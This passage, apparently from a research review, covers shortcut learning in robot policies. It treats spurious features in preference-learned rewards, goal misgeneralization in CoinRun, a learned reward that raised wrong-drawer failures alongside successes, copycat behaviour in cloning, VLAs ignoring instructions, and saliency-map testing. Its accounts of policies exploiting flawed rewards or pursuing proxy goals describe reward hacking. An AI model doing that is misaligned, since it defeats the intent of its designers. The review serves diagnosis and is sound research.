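
Tien and colleagues studied less systematic errors. Some of their simulated people chose the worse attempt with a probability that depended on how close the two rewards were, and some made random mistakes in 10% of answers. Others gave less weight to the early part of an attempt or skipped pairs where both attempts were poor. Accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high while the trained policies got much worse. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5%. Noise and distractors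 together did more harm than either alone, so mistakes in the answers can also make a learner more likely to learn shortcuts.

### Learning only from recorded attempts

A designer who has only a fixed set of recordings can't stage new scenes to break a correlation. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks for this situation. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal square while carrying a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Successful attempts end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the position or colour of the target is usually the same in training and varies in the test. The researchers also limited low-reward attempts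 to a tenth of the recordings, reasoning that serious failures are rare in real data because they are costly.

Their remedy, called IMPEC, changes which comparisons the person makes. The reward model keeps a probability distribution over its own weights, and the algorithm picks the recorded attempt whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most. The person then compares this attempt with others until its place in a single ranked list is clear. The ranking provides further comparisons without more questions, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A list of 30 attempts with no ties yields 435 pairs, far more than the number of questions needed to sort it. However, a wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong place and produce many wrong pairs, and the researchers tested the method only with fairly low noise.

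With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average return than standard preference learning on all six tasks, though the differences were small on two. On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC averaged 17.7 and the standard method 8.7. The standard method's results varied widely on that task because some runs learned the spurious goal and others didn't. The evidence is modest because each method had only five runs. Only one of the six differences reached p = 0.01, and the others had p-values from 0.08 to 0.37. In another test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times (p = 0.082). The standard method became as consistent as IMPEC only with ten times as many preference comparisons.

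### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn a shortcut even when its reward is correct. The best-known example is from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many levels, rewarding them only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

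Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. An ordinary success rate can hide the difference because an agent running right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline making random rightward moves.

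The shortcut was fairly easy to prevent in this game. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed. A similar shortcut was harder to prevent in a maze task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

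A spurious feature can enter through the reward or through the policy's training. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, it entered the reward, and the policy successfully optimised that reward. In CoinRun, the reward was right, but the policy's training left the goal ambiguous. A robot that learns from preferences is exposed to both problems, so correcting its reward doesn't guarantee that its policy will pursue the right goal.

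### When success and failure rise together

The experiments by Tien, Hwang, Chen and their colleagues used preferences from simulated people. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three recent robot reward models with the judgements of real people who had watched real robots. The models ranked 72–77% of pairs as people did on simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52–62% on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. In one example, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, but all three models' scores kept rising as the lid approached the table. The study isn't a direct replication, because the models hadn't learned from human preferences over these videos, but it suggests that visible progress is a common spurious feature in robot rewards.

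Optimising such a reward can raise a robot's success rate while also making one kind of failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had trained that model partly on video comparisons that they constructed without asking people for new preferences. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When Luo and colleagues instead trained the arm on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

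Robometer had looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.850. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, the probability was 0.539, barely better than chance. For the other failures, in which the arm mostly made little progress, it was about 0.914. Wrong-drawer attempts lowered the overall figure only slightly because they made up just 17% of the failures (0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850).

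The same easy cases explain why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The ideal policy under that penalty multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by $e^{\kappa r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the attempt's reward and $\kappa$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. When $\kappa$ is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. If we assign every attempt its group's average reward and set $\kappa$ to 2 for illustration, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%. A designer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the rise in wrong-drawer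 failures.

The result carried over to a physical arm. Its initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. After training in simulation, it did so in 24.2% of trials with Robometer and 10.0% with the completion signal, though the size of the gap is uncertain because there were three training runs per reward. This qualifies the finding by Tien and colleagues that true performance collapses. Luo and colleagues also found a collapse when optimisation was strong enough to concentrate on the highest-scoring attempts and those attempts were wrong-object failures.

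Their explanation also gives designers a test they can run before training. The designer scores a batch of the initial policy's attempts and checks whether acting on the wrong object scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their main studies, though they made two of those predictions only after training. Someone has to label the wrong-object attempts, so the test can catch only the kinds of failure that people have thought to look for.

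## Do large robot policies take shortcuts, and how is that tested?

Most large robot policies learn by behavioural cloning, without any reward. The network learns to predict a demonstrator's next action from what the robot observed at that moment. It can come to rely on anything in the observation that improves the prediction, whether or not it guided the demonstrator.

### Policies that copy the previous action

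de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, ask the reader to imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the full camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

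The shortcut in the laptop example failed when somebody moved the laptop, but a shortcut can also fail without anyone changing the scene. A cloned policy's actions affect what it observes later, so a correlation can break simply because the policy has replaced the demonstrator. In the braking example, the light came on at the right times while the driver controlled the pedal. Once the network takes over, it brakes only when the light is on, but the light comes on only after the network brakes.

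To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies that received it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra number predicted held-out actions better but scored lower in play. The researchers also cite another group's earlier driving experiment, in which a policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.49 collisions compared with the other policy's 3.38.

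A policy can learn to copy the previous action because people rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem and illustrate it with a car at a traffic light. Suppose a recording has 60 frames of braking at a red light followed by 40 frames of driving. A policy that always repeats the last action correctly predicts 98 of the 99 actions after the first, but if it controls a stationary car, the car never moves off.

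A policy can often infer its previous action from two successive observations, even if it doesn't receive that action directly. Wen and colleagues trained policies on pairs of observations in six simulated movement tasks, then measured how well a second network could predict each action from the nine before it. The cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six tasks, and on a hopping task the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward, and some cloned policies for a running robot never started to move.

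Later work found the same problem, and *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as names for it. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes a self-driving car that brakes late for a pedestrian, or not at all, because it keeps repeating its previous actions. According to *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a policy with this problem usually has low error on recorded actions but performs poorly once it acts for itself.

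More recent results suggest that long histories cause difficulties besides copying. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) addresses the opposite concern, that policies fail to capture how past and future decisions depend on each other, and trains them to predict their past actions as well as their future ones. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) retested this method and found that longer histories still didn't always help, and that part of the benefit came from freezing the network that processes the images, which is a separate design choice.

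### One instruction, another task

A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns many tasks, and the instruction is supposed to determine which one it performs. If the scene alone is enough to identify the task, the model can predict the demonstrator's actions without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues found shortcuts in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separate projects. In a simulator that reproduces scenes from two of those projects, they told the policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a coke can instead. The spoon task occurs in one project's data and the coke task only in the other's, so the policies were performing a task from a different project than the instruction.

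They then produced a similar failure on a physical arm. A tissue bag and a snack bag lay on the table in every demonstration. The left camera filmed 20 demonstrations of putting the tissue bag on a plate, and the right camera filmed 20 with the snack bag. After fine-tuning on these data, $\pi_0$ tended to choose the bag that had been paired with the current camera in the demonstrations, whatever the instruction.

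To measure this, people watched videos of the trials and scored each one 1 if the robot clearly performed the task associated with the camera, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. When the cameras and instructions were swapped, the average score was 0.6 and the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials. In another experiment, a banana always appeared with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with the right camera and a bare table. The average score was 0.8. These figures are rough because each condition had only around ten trials, but the errors follow the pairing in the training data too closely for poor execution to explain them.

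### Why pooled datasets create shortcuts

Xing and colleagues trace the problem to how large robot datasets pool recordings from different laboratories, each covering a few tasks in a few scenes. Of the 182,158 tasks they counted in Open X-Embodiment, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset. The room shown in a recording can therefore identify the laboratory that made it, and so which tasks are likely.

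Their theory measures this in bits. The entropy $H$ of a factor is the uncertainty about its value, so four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the amount by which knowing $v$ reduces the uncertainty about $u$. Here $u$ is the position of the object and $v$ the camera viewpoint. The researchers use a normalised version,

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

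which is 0 if the two factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Suppose two sub-datasets of equal size have no positions and no viewpoints in common, and that within each one, position and viewpoint are independent. Specifying a position in the pooled data takes one bit to say which sub-dataset it comes from, plus the average entropy within the sub-datasets. The same holds for viewpoints:

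$$H(u) = 1 + \tfrac12\big[H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big], \qquad H(v) = 1 + \tfrac12\big[H(v_1)+H(v_2)\big].$$

A viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset the scene belongs to, which is worth one bit. It reveals nothing further about the position, because the two are independent within each sub-dataset. So $I(u,v) = 1$. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

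If each laboratory films one position from one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the result is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. If each uses four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, the four entropies are 2 bits each, $C = 8$ and the result is 4/12, or 0.33. The viewpoint then narrows eight possible positions to four. The viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty, since the mutual information is one bit in both cases. Variety within the sub-datasets makes the shortcut less useful because the policy needs other information to choose among the remaining positions.

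Overlap between the sub-datasets weakens the shortcut itself. If both laboratories use a certain viewpoint, that viewpoint no longer reveals which of them made the recording. Let $O$ measure the overlap, from 0 when the sub-datasets share nothing to 4 when they share every position and viewpoint. Xing and colleagues give the bound

$$\bar I(u,v) \le \frac{4-O}{C+4-O}.$$

If the two laboratories in the second example share half their positions and half their viewpoints, $O$ is 2 and the bound falls from 0.33 to 2/10, or 0.2. The exact value is 0.1.

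However, the bound can fail unless each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets, a condition the proof leaves out. Suppose both laboratories use a banana and a watermelon, and a left and a right camera. The first uses the banana in 90% of its recordings and, independently, the left camera in 90%. The second uses each in 10%. The laboratories share all four values, so $O = 4$ and the bound is 0. Yet in the pooled data, 82% of the left-camera recordings show the banana task, and the exact value of $\bar I$ is 0.32. Laboratories that want to remove a shortcut therefore need to use the same objects and viewpoints in similar proportions.

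The theory also doesn't explain why a policy would rely on the camera viewpoint when the instruction identifies the task just as well. Xing and colleagues suggest that this happens because images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do. In a simple linear model whose weights start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its input varies together with the action. If the gap between two viewpoints becomes ten times as large, the first step towards relying on viewpoint also becomes about ten times as large. For large networks, this explanation is a hypothesis based on a much simpler model.

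### Breaking the link in simulation

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with demonstrations that combine camera images, instructions and actions. In each of the ten tasks in its Spatial suite, the robot moves a bowl onto a red plate, and the instruction says where the bowl starts, for instance in the top drawer. They built two sub-datasets with different starting positions and ranges of camera angle, using 200 demonstrations per task. They then tested the starting positions from one sub-dataset at the camera angles from the other.

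They trained three models: MiniVLA, a VLA with fewer than a billion parameters; $\pi_0$, which had already trained on large robot datasets; and Diffusion Policy, which takes images but no instructions. When each sub-dataset covered a narrow range of angles and the two ranges were far apart, all three models relied on the viewpoint and had a success rate of zero in the crossed tests. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together brought some success. The robots stopped going to the wrong position before they learned to complete the right task, so a model could improve while its success rate stayed at zero.

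Adding more bowl positions to each sub-dataset reduced the shortcut in the two VLAs but not in Diffusion Policy, possibly because it had no instruction to use instead. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each of the ten tasks its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success in the crossed tests fell to zero. This effectively split the data into ten sub-datasets, each with one task and one viewpoint.

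Gerigk and colleagues repeated this experiment with a wider set of VLAs, producing the swapped-angle results for $\pi_0$ and SmolVLA described earlier. They counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position than to the right one. With the widest gap between viewpoints, the averages over three training runs were as follows.

| Policy | Success with trained pairings | Success with crossed pairings | Shortcuts with crossed pairings |
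|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| $\pi_0$ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

The newer $\pi_{0.5}$ did no better than $\pi_0$. SmolVLA-VLM is the same as SmolVLA except that its action-producing part started from random weights instead of weights already trained on robot actions. SmolVLA-V1 uses an earlier vision-language network. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the vision-language networks compared, but the variant built on it had a high shortcut rate and little success. Shortcut rates also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 26 percentage points for SmolVLA-V1 and 28 for SmolVLA-VLM.

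### Success without an instruction

Leading VLAs succeed nearly every time on the ordinary LIBERO tests, which pair scenes and instructions as in training. Other researchers have since released altered versions of the benchmark. According to Gerigk and colleagues, LIBERO-Plus shows that VLAs are brittle when the scene contains distracting objects, the initial state changes or the images vary in other ways. LIBERO-PRO is meant to separate general ability from memorisation.

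A simpler check is to remove the instruction or make it meaningless. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, did this with policies whose instructions mix words with pictures of objects. On the easiest test level, one policy's success rate fell from 82.7% to 56.7% when random words replaced the real ones, and to 36.3% when the researchers masked the words entirely. The pictures remained, so the policy could still tell which objects were involved, but it had to infer what to do with them from something other than the words.

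Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, removed the whole instruction from three VLAs that others had already trained on LIBERO.

| Policy | Success with instruction | Success without instruction | Success without instruction, Goal suite only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

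The first two columns are averages over four suites. In the Goal suite, the scene stays the same and the tasks differ mainly in their instructions, so a policy that doesn't see the instruction can do little better than guess. In the other suites, the scene is often enough to identify the task, so a policy can score high while making almost no use of language.

A policy that succeeds without an instruction may still follow instructions when it has them. A person who sees a bowl beside an empty plate might also guess what to do, then do something else when told to. A more informative test is to give the policy a different feasible task in the familiar scene. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark for this, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes. Some involve objects that were only in the background during training, and others involve several steps or new objects. They ran each task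 50 times and recorded whether the robot touched the object named in the instruction, whether it completed the instructed task, and whether it completed the old training task instead. The averages below include a fourth policy, X-VLA.

| Policy | Touched the instructed object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| $\pi_0$ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
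| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the old task far more often than the one they had been told to do. The two tests disagree for $\pi_0$. Its 18.5% success rate without an instruction suggests that it depends heavily on language, but when the instruction named a new task, it carried out the old one 45% of the time. An empty instruction may be an unusual input that disrupts the policy, which would make success without an instruction a poor measure of how well the policy follows one.

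Some of these failures could reflect a lack of skill, because the policies had little or no training on the new tasks. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the old target objects from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions. Average success across OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore do some of the new tasks but were drawn to the old objects when they were present. The policies still failed 60% of the time on average, and those failures must have other causes, including missing skills.

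On a physical arm, the researchers fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The policy went for the middle cup in eight of ten trials when told to take the left one, and in seven when told to take the right one. It picked up the middle cup successfully every time. In another scene, where it had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, it often went on to move the banana when told to move only the apple. The researchers also propose a way to strengthen the instruction's influence while the policy runs, without retraining it.

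### How to run a counterfactual test

These experiments share a procedure that a tester can apply to other policies:

1. List the factors that might have influenced the policy, using records of how people collected the data. Likely candidates include the camera position, background, lighting, object colours, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. Note which values occurred with which tasks.
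2. Run the policy with the pairings it had in training. This gives a baseline on the same robot and with the same objects as the later runs.
3. Change one factor at a time and hold the rest fixed. If the tester changes both the camera and the tablecloth, a drop in success can't show which of them mattered.
4. Include a swapped pairing. If task A always occurred with cue A and task B with cue B, test task A with cue B and task B with cue A.
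5. Record what the robot tried to do as well as whether it succeeded, then compare the conditions.

Swapping the pairing has an advantage over introducing a new cue. If a policy fails with a tablecloth it has never encountered, the unfamiliar pattern may have disrupted its vision. In a swapped test, both the task and the cue are familiar, and only their combination is new. A policy that relies on the cue should also make a specific error, which is to carry out the task originally paired with that cue.

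A low success rate with swapped pairings isn't enough to identify a shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues trained SmolVLA in another simulator to place a block on a left or right mat, with a different background colour for each task. It succeeded in 98% of trials with the trained pairings. With the colours swapped, it succeeded in 5% and never attempted the task that the background had been paired with in training. The swap clearly affected its behaviour, but a tester who looked only at the success rates would have wrongly concluded that it used the background to choose the task.

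Suppose a tester runs 20 trials in each condition, and the policy succeeds in 18 with matched pairings and 6 with swapped ones. The observed rates are 0.90 and 0.30, but with so few trials they are uncertain. A standard 95% interval for an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, known as the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

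The interval for the success rate is about 0.70–0.97 in the matched condition and 0.15–0.52 in the swapped one. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If 12 of the 14 failures in the swapped condition were attempts at the other task, the tester would have good evidence of a shortcut.

Twenty trials are too few to detect weaker dependences reliably. If the policy had succeeded 14 times in the swapped condition instead of 6, the interval for that condition would be 0.48–0.85, which overlaps the first interval, and the data would be compatible with no difference. The intervals also describe only the one policy tested. To support a claim about a training method, the tester would need to run several separately trained policies, given how much the shortcut rates of the SmolVLA variants differed between runs.

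Changing one factor at a time can miss a shortcut that depends on two cues together. For example, a policy might decide between two tasks by majority vote among the instruction, the colour of the cup and the background. If a tester swaps only the colour or only the background, the other two cues outvote it and the robot does the right task. If she swaps both, the robot does the wrong one. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten factors that each have two values, and 20 trials per condition, a baseline and ten single changes take 220 runs, while all 1,024 combinations take 20,480.

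Some factors are also hard to change without changing others. Moving a camera may hide part of an object or change how large it looks, so the policy may fail because the image no longer contains information it needs.

The test's most serious limit is that it can't find a factor nobody thought to vary. If a laboratory filmed one task in the morning and another in the afternoon, the policy might distinguish them by the shadows on the table. A tester who swapped only cameras, cups and tablecloths under the same lamp would miss this. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate shortcuts but don't identify which correlations the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment exploit. They call for diagnostic and interpretability methods that could find the spurious features automatically.

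## What can a saliency map tell us about a policy?

A saliency map scores every part of the camera image by its influence on one decision. Unlike a counterfactual test, it doesn't require anyone to choose the features to check in advance, so it might reveal that a robot depends on a shadow nobody had considered. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Saliency maps explain single actions, and *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classes them as tools for developers and experts.

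### Two ways to score a pixel

The simplest score is a gradient. If $f$ is one of the policy's outputs, such as how far the arm moves sideways, and $x_i$ is the darkness of pixel $i$, the score is $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, or how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. Anyone with access to the network's internals can compute it for all the pixels at once.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the arm's sideways movement grows with the darkness of the laptop's patch of the image, reaches its maximum of 1 at a darkness of 0.5, and stays at 1 for darker patches. If the laptop's darkness is 0.9, a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero even though the laptop is the reason for the detour. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) also objects that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends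 to produce something unlike any real image.

Their alternative is to blur one small patch at a time and measure how much the policy's output changes. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A(I)$ a blurred copy of it and $M$ a soft-edged spot centred on the pixel of interest. The altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The blur makes the policy less certain about what is at that spot without adding a new object, as a grey square would. The score is

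$$S = \tfrac12 \lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw scores that the network gives to the possible actions before turning them into probabilities. In the laptop example, with a single output, a blur that lowers the darkness to 0.3 cuts the sideways movement from 1 to 0.6, so $S = \tfrac12(0.4)^2 = 0.08$.

Blurring can also miss features that the policy uses. If the arm steers away whenever the policy detects either the laptop's screen or its keyboard, the arm will still steer away when only one is blurred, so both can score zero.

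### Changes that don't affect the chosen action

The squared change can also be large when the policy's decision hasn't changed at all. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found this in chess, where removing the white queen changes the value of nearly every move, so earlier methods highlighted her even when she had no part in the move that the program chose. Their method, SARFA, starts from the program's estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how well each action $a$ will turn out in state $s$. It converts these estimates into shares that add up to one, using the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ and $Q(s,a)$ in place of the reward. It then computes $\Delta p$, the drop in the chosen action's share when something in the scene changes. This measures specificity. For relevance, it leaves out the chosen action, recomputes the shares of the others before and after the change, and measures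 how far they have shifted with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero if they haven't shifted. The final score is the harmonic mean of $\Delta p$ and $K = 1/(1+D)$:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Suppose a robot arm can go left, straight on or right, with values of 2, 1 and 0, and it goes left. We can compare the two scores by using these three numbers for both.

| Blurred patch | Values after the blur | Squared-change score | SARFA score |
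|---|---|---|---|
| Table edge | 5, 4, 3 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Mug | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0.48 |
| Laptop | 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.62 |

The order reverses. Blurring the table edge raises all the values equally, which leaves the choice unchanged, so SARFA correctly gives the edge a score of zero. Blurring the mug makes going right the best option, so the arm would change course. The policy therefore depends causally on the mug, but SARFA lowers the mug's score because the blur mainly affects an action that the arm didn't take. SARFA measures only how much a feature supports the chosen action, which is narrower than causal dependence.

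Puri and colleagues gave 40 fairly strong chess players 15 puzzles. The players solved 56.67% without a map, 72.41% with SARFA's maps and 40.84% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, so a bad map can evidently be worse than none. But the study measured whether a map helps people find a good move, not whether it correctly describes how the program found it.

### Joint angles and motor torques

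A robot policy usually receives joint positions and speeds as well as images, and it may output a torque for each motor. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, adapted a method called relevance propagation to such policies. It starts with the output and works backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance $R_j$ among the inputs $x_i$ that contributed to it:

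$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j.$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If an image feature contributes 3 to a unit and a joint angle contributes 1, the image feature receives 75% of the unit's relevance and the joint angle receives 25%.

The rule assumes that inputs are positive, as pixel values are. A joint angle of −0.5 with a weight of −2 contributes +1, but the rule ignores negative weights and would give it no credit. Kim and Choi flip the signs of both the input and the weight, which preserves the contribution, and treat negative torques similarly. They also weight each motor by how far its torque moves the robot's hand.

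In four tasks, the image received about 20% to 60% of the relevance, and the robot's own joint and hand measurements received the rest. The image's share was high at the start of a movement, when the policy had to identify the target, and then fell. It rose again when the researchers moved the target partway through. This pattern makes sense, and two other attribution methods gave similar results.

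In the heat maps for a peg insertion task, a point on top of the desk scored high, and in those for a door-opening task, irrelevant points scored higher than the others. The robots completed the tasks anyway. Kim and Choi conclude that a policy can succeed without relying on task-relevant parts of the image. The desk may instead have served as a constant. A feature that never moves adds the same number to the calculation each time, and this kind of method can assign it relevance even if it never helped the policy distinguish one situation from another. Moving or covering the desk would help to decide between these explanations. Checking whether attribution methods agree would not help, because they all work backwards through the same network and, as Kim and Choi note, there is no true value of relevance to check them against.

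### The planted hint

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut. They added a few pixels to the top of every frame in three Atari games. These pixels encoded a strong expert agent's most likely move for one group of agents and were random for a control group. Both groups learned to predict the expert's moves, but only the first could use the pixels to do so.

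After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the first group's maps highlighted the hint pixels.

The researchers then showed 31 students two agents playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 48.4% chose the agent that relied on the hint and 35.5% chose the control. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 25.8% chose the agent that relied on the hint and 58.1% chose the control. Every student saw the ordinary videos first, so a second viewing may explain some of the shift, though many said they changed their minds because the agent that relied on the hint was watching "the green dots".

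The result shows that a saliency map can reveal a shortcut that is not apparent from the agent's score or visible behaviour. This was an easy case, though. The hint appeared alone in a corner of the screen, so viewers could identify it by its location, and they could compare the agent with a control agent.

### One bright patch, three explanations

On a table, several explanations can fit the same bright region of a saliency map. Suppose the map for the coffee-carrying arm is bright over the laptop. The policy might have learned to steer around laptops, to steer around any dark rectangle, or to steer to the right whenever something covers that particular spot on the table. If the laptop triggers a sideways movement of 1 and the blur reduces this to 0, the score is $\tfrac12(1-0)^2 = 0.5$ under all three rules. The viewer therefore has to guess which rule the policy learned, and most people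 would guess that it avoids laptops because that is why they would steer around that spot themselves.

Changing the scene separates the rules:

| Scene | Avoids laptops | Avoids dark rectangles | Turns right if the spot is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black laptop in the usual spot | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Black laptop elsewhere on the arm's path | Detour around the laptop | Detour around the laptop | Passes over the laptop |
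| Black tray in the usual spot | No detour | Detour | Detour |
| White laptop in the usual spot | Detour | No detour | Detour |

A fourth policy might make the same detour whatever is on the table. Blurring the laptop wouldn't change the policy's output, so the map would be dark there. This suggests that a map is better at casting doubt on an explanation than at confirming one, though a tester would still have to rule out blind spots like the screen and keyboard.

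Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers make such checks. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. For 40 of these claims (87%), researchers used the map to propose what the agent had learned. Only three of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps from other runs of the game.

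They then tested three saliency-map interpretations of their own, using a version of Atari that let them change the game's state. Moving the bricks this way produces an ordinary game frame, unlike blurring, which produces an image the game could never show.

In Breakout, the saliency map was bright around a gap in the bricks, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at such "tunnels". If they do, the map should stay bright around the gap wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the brightness around the gap varied with its position, and mirroring the ball and paddle as well didn't restore it. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. The agent may still have aimed at the original gap, because the experiment measured the saliency map and not where the agent sent the ball.

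In Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down. The agent earned different rewards under each change, typically because it died early, but the score's brightness followed nearly the same course throughout. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but the brightness gave almost no indication of how the agent would respond when the score changed.

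The third reading was that enemies become more salient as they approach. In 1,000 frames, the relationship was very weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. When the researchers moved the enemies, they found no significant effect for any of the five. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to come up with hypotheses and testing them by other means. Their experiments show that a plausible reading can easily be wrong, but not how often this happens, because they used only one kind of agent in two games.

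### Maps of a learned reward

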